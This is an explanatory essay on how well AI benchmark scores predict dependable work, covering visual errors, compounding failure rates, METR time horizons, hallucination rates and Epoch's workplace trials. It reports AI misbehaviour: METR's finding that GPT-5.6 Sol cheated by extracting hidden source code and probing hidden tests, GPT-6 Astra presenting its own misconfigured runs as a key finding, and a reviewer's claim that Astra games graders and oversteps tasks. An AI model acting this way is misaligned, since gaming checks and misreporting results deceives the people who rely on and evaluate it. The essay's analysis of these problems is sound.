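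Reading the colour is a separate difficulty. Neon light spills onto whatever is near it, and a patch that covers the edges of two letters mixes their colours. A white letter between two pink ones may look pink. Finally, the model has to write the colours in order. The last two are both blue, so it may mistake the second for a repetition and leave it out.

Longer reasoning can help with the spelling and the order, since a model can write out each word and number its letters. It helps much less when the encoder has blurred a colour, because a model that initially identified the colour as pink may reason carefully from that mistake.

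Small error rates add up quickly on a question like this. If a model identified each colour correctly 99.5 percent of the time, with independent errors, it would get all five right on 97.5 percent of tries, close to the leaders' accuracy on single answers. If the three variants also had five words each, full credit for the family would require 80 correct colours (5 colours × 4 prompts × 4 tries). The model would get full credit only 67 percent of the time (0.995^80).

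### What a second visual test found

In October 2026 Scale AI and the AI company Elorian released a test with a similar name. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes 522 questions about things a scene implies but doesn't show, 288 about still images and 234 about video clips. One example in Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) shows a striped flag against the sky and asks which way the wind is blowing, and the answer is towards the camera.

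Twenty people answered 93.1 percent of the questions correctly. The best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, answered 53.6 percent correctly at its highest reasoning setting. On still images alone, the figures were 94.1 and 55.6 percent. Scale Labs, which runs the live leaderboard, now lists Gemini 4 Argon first with 55.4 percent. That lead is well within the margin of error, which is about four points for each score.

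People find Humanity's First Exam about as easy as Guo and colleagues' test, since the exam's raters averaged 90.8 percent on a single attempt. Models do worse on Guo and colleagues' test. One model scored 53.6 percent on it, while a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8 percent of the exam's questions correctly on a single try. Guo and colleagues threw out any question that a sharp close-up would make obvious, which would probably have excluded the coffee mugs. The low scores on their test therefore can't confirm that models are bad at counting mugs.

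The reasons for the failures are more useful evidence. Guo and colleagues attributed 53 percent of 8,573 wrong first attempts to perception, such as misjudging an object's size or the direction it faced, 41 percent to wrong conclusions about what the picture didn't show, and only 5 percent to faulty logic. Perception was the largest source of error even on a test meant to exclude questions of pure eyesight. Three rounds of reviewers chose these questions for being clear and having an answer everyone could agree on. Sight is therefore unlikely to show up as a weakness only because Google DeepMind picked its seeds by looking for model errors.

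Models repeat some of these errors much more consistently than Astra appears to repeat its errors on the exam. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each wrongly said on all three attempts that the wind was blowing the flag from right to left across the frame. Elorian gives five more questions on which the three models gave the same wrong answer every time. These examples are hand-picked, but Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern across the test. When at least five models failed a question, typically 80 percent of those models failed for the same reason.

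The test also provides more evidence about reasoning. Guo and colleagues ran three models at different reasoning settings and scored them on each of eleven skills. The table gives the simple average of the eleven scores, in percent, with a dash where they didn't report a setting.

| Model | Medium | High | Extra high | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40 | 46 | 47 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44 | 44 | 45 | – |
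| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40 | 40 | – | – |

Extra reasoning helped Astra, mostly in the step from medium to high, but made almost no difference to the other two. Astra's gains were uneven. Its score for working out what had happened before a scene rose from 48 to 64, then fell to 50 at the next setting. On judging what is within reach, it scored 22 percent at both the lowest and the highest setting. Kelly and colleagues' description of "far smaller gains" on visual tasks therefore seems fair beyond their own exam, though a model that starts from a low reasoning setting may still improve noticeably.

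*Perception First* (2026) describes attempts to improve a model on ImplicitQA, a set of questions about things a video implies. Every added reasoning procedure lowered the score. Prompting the model to look for depth cues did the most harm, lowering the score by 5.8 points because the model abandoned impressions that had been correct. Taking a vote among several answers helped, but the benefit levelled off at five answers. Sharper video and more frames per second didn't help, which suggests that lost visual detail isn't the whole problem.

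### Cropping, zooming and code

A model with the right tools can crop a picture and enlarge the part it needs, so that the same letter covers many more patches. It can also write a program to measure a colour or a distance. The exam allowed neither, so its scores measure what models can do without these tools, with as much thinking as their settings allowed.

Guo and colleagues tested how much tools help by giving models 388 of their questions twice, once directly and once inside a coding agent, a program that lets a model write and run code in many steps. With Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 41.2 to 57.7 percent and Claude Opus 5 from 30.8 to 51.3 percent. With OpenAI's agent, Codex, the two models tested gained between 5 and 7.5 points. The best combination, Codex with GPT-6 Astra, reached 59.3 percent, far below the 93.1 percent that people scored.

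The Claude models also thought for longer inside the agent, using over 42,000 tokens per question compared with about 3,000 without it, which may explain some of their improvement. But a higher reasoning setting barely helped the newer Claude Opus 5.5, so the main cause was probably the chance to look again.

The tools reduced some kinds of error but barely changed others. Across all four combinations, total first-attempt failures fell from 944 to 759. Missed clues fell from 154 to 110 and misjudged sizes from 137 to 105. But the models confused objects that overlap in the picture with objects that actually line up 101 times, compared with 102 before. Enlarging a flat picture doesn't add information about depth. The agents also sometimes analysed a picture for so long that they abandoned a correct first interpretation.

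Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) shows in more detail how models use such tools. It has 161 questions about scientific images, and a model earns credit for a question only if it answers correctly on all three runs. One question asks for the molecular weight of a faint protein spot on a gel, which can be read from the spot's height. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image once and answered correctly in six turns. Claude Sonnet 5.5 measured pixels, drew reference lines and answered correctly in 18 turns. Grok 4.7 took 27 turns and looked at the image 20 times, but answered incorrectly, seemingly because it measured the printed label instead of the spot.

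Tools don't remove the inconsistency either. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro each solved about three quarters of the questions at least once, but Astra solved 63 percent on all three runs and Kimi only 45 percent. These questions are much harder than the exam's, so the size of the gaps doesn't apply to the exam. But the gaps do show that a model can zoom, crop and measure and still give different answers to the same question.

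The exam's ban on tools may also have affected how the models ranked. Claude Fable 5.2, which trails Astra by 18.7 points on the exam, came first in Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026), which Google DeepMind also designed. In that test, models use architectural drawings, engineering schematics and clinical scans to produce reports, spreadsheets and slides, and they can run code and inspect images. Fable met 57 percent of the harder criteria, weighted by importance, and Gemini 4 Carbon met 54 percent. Fable's lead is consistent with the large gains that other Claude models made inside Claude Code, but it doesn't show that tools made up for weak sight, because the work also depends on other skills.

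Anyone could test whether the exam's failures are mainly failures of sight by running its public prompts with and without a cropping tool. If the public sample has the same mix as the whole exam, about 65 of the 112 prompts contain an image. The tool should help most on questions about small letters or half-hidden mugs. If the errors remained with the tool, poor resolution would be an unlikely cause.

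### The errors without a visual cause

Even a model with perfect sight would lose some credit on this exam. If visual errors lose as much credit on average as other errors, removing all of them would raise the five leading models' average main score from 85.8 to about 96 percent, and Astra's from 92.4 to about 98. That would close most of the gap to a perfect score, but the remaining failures would still be on questions that Google DeepMind considers easy.

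The errors on text are also harder to excuse. Constraint satisfaction and algorithmic execution, which use no pictures, account for 21 of the 57 text-only families. A model that breaks an instruction about wording or misapplies a simple rule has received every character of the question, so the error can't be blamed on an unclear image. If Astra's errors divide the same way as the total, about 19 of its 72 wrong answers weren't visual. Even if all 19 were on text prompts, its error rate there would be only 1.4 percent, but that would still disappoint someone who expects a model never to fail at such tasks.

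Text errors should be easier to reduce, since extra reasoning helps with them. If extra reasoning removed half of the non-visual errors and none of the visual ones, the visual share of errors would rise from 73 to 84 percent. A higher share on a later leaderboard could therefore mean that models had improved at text without getting worse at reading pictures.

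## Whether the score predicts dependable work

Many readers will use the leaderboard to decide which model they can trust to work alone. Whether the exam helps them depends partly on whether wrong answers are caught. If a machine catches them, a model can be useful even if it rarely succeeds, but if nobody checks, even GPT-6.2 Astra's 97.8 percent on single answers may be too low.

### When one success is enough

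Because a proof written in Lean 4 either passes the checker or fails, a laboratory can let a model attempt a problem hundreds of times and keep the proof that passes. If each independent try has a 1 percent chance of success, 500 tries will produce at least one proof 99.3 percent of the time (1 − 0.99^500). The failed attempts use computation, but nobody has to read them. Models can produce new mathematics and still miscount mugs largely because a mathematical result needs only one success, while the exam's main score requires sixteen in a row.

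Most office work falls between these extremes, because a person can check it at some cost. Suppose a job takes H minutes to do by hand and C minutes to check, the check catches every error, and the person redoes whatever the model got wrong. If the model is right with probability p, using it takes C + (1 − p)H minutes on average. That is less than H whenever

p > C/H.

If a half-hour job takes three minutes to check, a model saves time if it is right more than 10 percent of the time. If checking takes 27 minutes, the model has to be right more than 90 percent of the time. If nobody checks, the success rate a user needs depends on how much harm each error does.

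Automatic checks can also fail, because a program may pass its tests without doing the job its user wanted. In June, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software (METR, 2026). In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR's estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how METR treated the runs with cheating.

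How easily a task can be checked also affects what models learn. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This is easiest when a computer can recognise success. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's latest tests of abilities that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), these tests now include tasks that require judgement, on which models did worse than on coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

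Humanity's First Exam uses questions that a marker can grade objectively to stand in for work that nobody would check. In principle, a company could train a model on millions of similar questions, and the model could improve at them without improving at work whose quality is hard to measure.

### How errors add up over a long task

A long job gives a model many chances to go wrong. If every step has to be right and the model has an independent 98 percent chance of getting each one right, it completes a 50-step job only 36 percent of the time (0.98^50). The table shows how quickly the chance of a flawless job falls.

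| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | under 0.01% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

Real jobs usually go better than this, for two reasons. Agents can notice their mistakes, for example when a program crashes or a total doesn't match. An agent that errs on 2 percent of steps but catches and repairs four out of five errors has an effective error rate of 0.4 percent, and completes 50 steps 82 percent of the time. Errors also cluster in particular jobs. An agent that never errs on 96 percent of jobs but gets half the steps wrong on the other 4 percent has an average success rate of 98 percent per step, yet completes 96 percent of jobs. Astra's errors on the exam cluster in the same way.

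In 2025 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of compounding for whole tasks. It assumes that an agent runs the same risk of failure in every minute of a task, where the minutes are those a human expert would need. The success rate then has a half-life, like a radioactive substance. If T50 is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, its chance of completing a task of length t is

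S(t) = 2^(−t/T50).

An agent that completes half of all two-hour tasks would complete a quarter of four-hour tasks and a sixteenth of eight-hour ones. Solving the equation for an 80 percent success rate gives a task length of 0.32 × T50, and solving it for 99 percent gives 0.0145 × T50, or about one sixty-ninth of T50.

METR's measurements provide a way to test this. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and times them, then runs each agent six times on every task. It fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the time people took. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve passes through 50 percent, and the 80 percent horizon is defined the same way. The table compares METR's figures for two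 older models with those from Ord's formula.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon from the half-life formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 44 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 4 h 40 min |

The GPT-5 figures also appear in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. The Claude figures predate a correction that lowered recent 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Even with a full 20 percent cut, the formula would give 3 hours 44 minutes for Claude's 80 percent horizon, over three times METR's figure.

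The formula is too optimistic about high success rates because tasks of the same length aren't equally hard for an agent. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. Its 50 percent horizon falls in that range, but a 50 percent chance of success roughly describes only the inconsistent third. GPT-5 probably lacked something it needed for the tasks it always failed, and it might have failed shorter tasks of the same kind too.

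Human time is also an uneven measure of risk. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with length. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for the AI systems. Ord's formula predicts that the success rate falls from 99 to 86 percent over that range for an agent with GPT-5's 50 percent horizon. Constant risk per minute is still a useful first guess, but the kind of task can matter more than its length.

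The horizons are rough estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimated how far they would move if METR's human testers were systematically faster or slower than typical experts. An error as large as the usual difference between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes could be anywhere from one hour to just over five. The doubling rate barely changed in any version of the analysis. METR warned in May that its tasks couldn't reliably measure the strongest models, those with horizons above 16 hours. Its November update added much longer tasks.

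METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. For GPT-5, Ord's formula gives a 99 percent horizon of two minutes, while extending METR's curve gives about half a minute. That is roughly how long a person might take to count some mugs or read the colours off a sign. The exam therefore covers the very short tasks that METR's estimates leave out. It also faces the problem METR foresaw, since a few ambiguous questions can noticeably lower its top scores.

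Scores on such questions are a poor guide to a day's work, because even tests made of long tasks can mislead. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimated METR horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about work inside the companies. At 80 percent success, the METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived those estimates from a general index of benchmark scores, so the conversion may account for some of the difference. But METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and worse again when people, rather than automatic tests, judge the whole result.

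### Other kinds of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, the Princeton study that ran each task five times, divides reliability into four parts. Consistency means behaving the same way from run to run. Robustness means coping with changes in the input or surroundings. Predictability means users can tell when the agent is likely to fail, for instance from its stated confidence. Safety concerns how much damage its failures do.

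The exam mostly measures consistency, and its three variants per seed also measure a little robustness. It doesn't measure predictability or safety. A model loses the same credit whether it admits that it can't see the fourth mug or confidently gives the wrong number. At work, someone else can take over if the model admits that it can't do something, but a confident mistake may go unnoticed.

Artificial Analysis tests something close to predictability with AA-Omniscience, which consists of 3,000 private factual questions that models answer once each, without tools. Apart from accuracy, it scores a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. At maximum effort, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 percent of the questions it couldn't answer correctly and GPT-6.2 Sol on 55 percent, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence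 Index* (2026). In October, the firm had measured 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

Astra's 59 percent is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't answer correctly, not among all the answers it gave. Only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more of the questions correctly. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 percent of the questions and guesses wrongly on 59 percent of the rest. It gives a wrong answer to about 24 percent of all questions, and 72 percent of the answers it gives are right. If another model knew just as much but guessed wrongly on only 4 percent of the rest, 97 percent of its answers would be right, which would make it much easier to rely on.

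Astra, the exam's leader, is the most consistent of the 18 models at elementary questions but does badly at declining questions it can't answer. This weakness has little effect on its exam score because it can answer almost all the exam's questions. A company that wants a model to count items in photographs has reason to prefer Astra to Carbon, but the hallucination rate is a strong reason to prefer Carbon for answering customers' factual questions from memory.

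A third ranking comes from GDPx, a set of 206 professional tasks in eleven fields, including law, finance, chip design and biology. The research firm SemiAnalysis made it with 14 companies that supply specialist data. The scores in the table come from *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026). A dash marks a missing figure.

| Model | Place on Humanity's First Exam | AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | GDPx score |
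|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1 | 59% | 19.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2 | 55% | – |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3 | – | 10.1% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 5 | 11% | 10.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 6 or lower | – | 16.4% |

Astra leads both the exam and GDPx, but the other three models with GDPx scores rank in opposite orders on the two tests. Carbon and Neon differ by less than two tasks, so only Fable's position clearly changes. Fable is well behind both Google models on simple questions but well ahead of them on professional work. Safety filters that block some requests probably lowered the GDPx scores of Fable and Astra, in which case Fable's real lead over the Google models is even larger. Four models are too few to measure how well one test predicts the other, but anyone who used the exam to choose between Fable and Neon for difficult professional work would probably have chosen wrongly.

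### Epoch's trial on its own work

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tests models on the work its employees do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November round, which tested six models. None met Epoch's standard for employees, not even Fable 5.2 and Astra, the two models at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

Epoch had run an earlier round in October, also with six models. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe its 11 tasks in *The Epoch Brief*. The tasks fell into five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee. It got one attempt at each task, without human help.

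Epoch graded the October results with a rubric, a list of the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65 percent. They still count this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. As with the exam's main score, meeting most of the requirements isn't enough. If a task had ten requirements and a model met each with an independent probability of 65 percent, it would meet all ten 1.3 percent of the time.

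The models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. They did worse when they had to pick up a pattern from examples or use judgement. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart cluttered with information, while a human designer made a simple one. Models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run.

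In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to test other models, and it set the limit on how much they could write so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Agents can do better than compounding error rates predict only if they notice their mistakes, but Astra based its conclusion on one. A test that asks a single question and takes a single answer can't detect this kind of failure.

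Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were roughly tied in Epoch's October round, while their successors are 18.7 points apart on the exam. The comparison is loose because the versions differ and Epoch used only 11 tasks, but it gives no evidence that a large lead on simple questions comes with a similar lead in office work.

One October result fits the rule about checking. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the trial because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart in one try "most of the time", and has partly automated that step in its daily work. That would not be reliable enough for unsupervised work, but an employee can see fairly quickly whether a simple chart is right, whereas checking an experiment's design may take nearly as long as designing it.

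### What users say about Astra

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, reviewed Astra three days after the exam's release in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The review describes the model as very intelligent but unwise. It says Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what its user wants. According to Mowshowitz, Astra is good at producing what an automatic grader will reward, which may differ from what the user meant, and it often goes beyond the task. Mowshowitz also reports that most of the feedback on Astra has been negative.

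This is one writer's opinion plus a selection of other people's posts, so it can't show how often Astra misunderstands a request. But two other sources partly support it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the launch that the company had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with". Kan and colleagues found OpenAI's newest models extremely unpleasant to use, but they argue that opinions on social media mostly reflect how pleasant a model is, and that few of the people posting have problems hard enough to show what Astra can do.

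The alignment section of GDPx, which tests whether models behave as their users would want, also provides some evidence against the complaint that Astra goes beyond its task. Mowshowitz quotes SemiAnalysis as reporting that Astra scored 37.6 percent on that section, four times the previous best, largely because it asked permission before acting and didn't leak personal data. Mowshowitz isn't convinced that such tests measure alignment well.

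If the reviews are right, the exam would mostly miss the weakness they describe, because its questions leave little doubt about what the user wants. Astra's critics complain about how it fills in details they didn't specify. Even constraint satisfaction, the closest category, tests only whether a model follows stated instructions.

### How far to rely on the score

Some unsupervised work requires a high score on simple questions. If a job consists of thousands of small tasks such as looking, counting and following rules, a model that gets one in fifty wrong will make many errors, even if it is very good at physics. A company that processed 10,000 such items a day with Astra's accuracy on the exam would get about 220 wrong. The number might be much lower on ordinary items, but the company would have to measure it.

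The requirement doesn't hold for every use. A model that searches for proofs can be useful even if it is bad at counting mugs, because Lean will reject incorrect proofs. An agent that can enlarge photographs may also be more reliable at visual work than its score without tools suggests. A low score should therefore worry a user most when the job resembles the exam, the model will have no tools and nobody will check its answers.

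A high score doesn't establish that a model is ready for long tasks. Kelly and colleagues consider reliability just as critical in agents, but their exam doesn't test agents, so it can't show whether a model can keep to a goal for several hours, fix its own mistakes or stop when it lacks information. Astra came first on the exam but didn't meet Epoch's standard. A low score is therefore a better reason to reject a model for unsupervised work than a high score is to trust it.

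Even on the exam's own questions, six tries are too few to show that a model is highly reliable. A model that fails a prompt 39 percent of the time will still answer it correctly all six times about 5 percent of the time (0.61^6). If a model answers all 24 attempts in a family correctly, and every attempt carries the same independent risk, a failure rate of up to about 12 percent remains plausible by the same standard. The pooled results give more information about the average question, but a user's job may depend on one particular kind of question.

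A company can do better by testing the model on its own work, with the same tools and instructions the model will have in use. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 percent, the company needs about 300 independent tries without an error, because a model that fails 1 percent of the time would pass all 300 only 4.9 percent of the time (0.99^300). It needs about 3,000 for a failure rate below one in a thousand. The tries should use different examples, since 300 runs on one invoice would reveal little about how the model handles the next. Such a test is cheap for short, repetitive jobs. But few companies could afford 300 runs of a task that takes a day and needs an expert to grade it, so they will have to keep someone checking the work.
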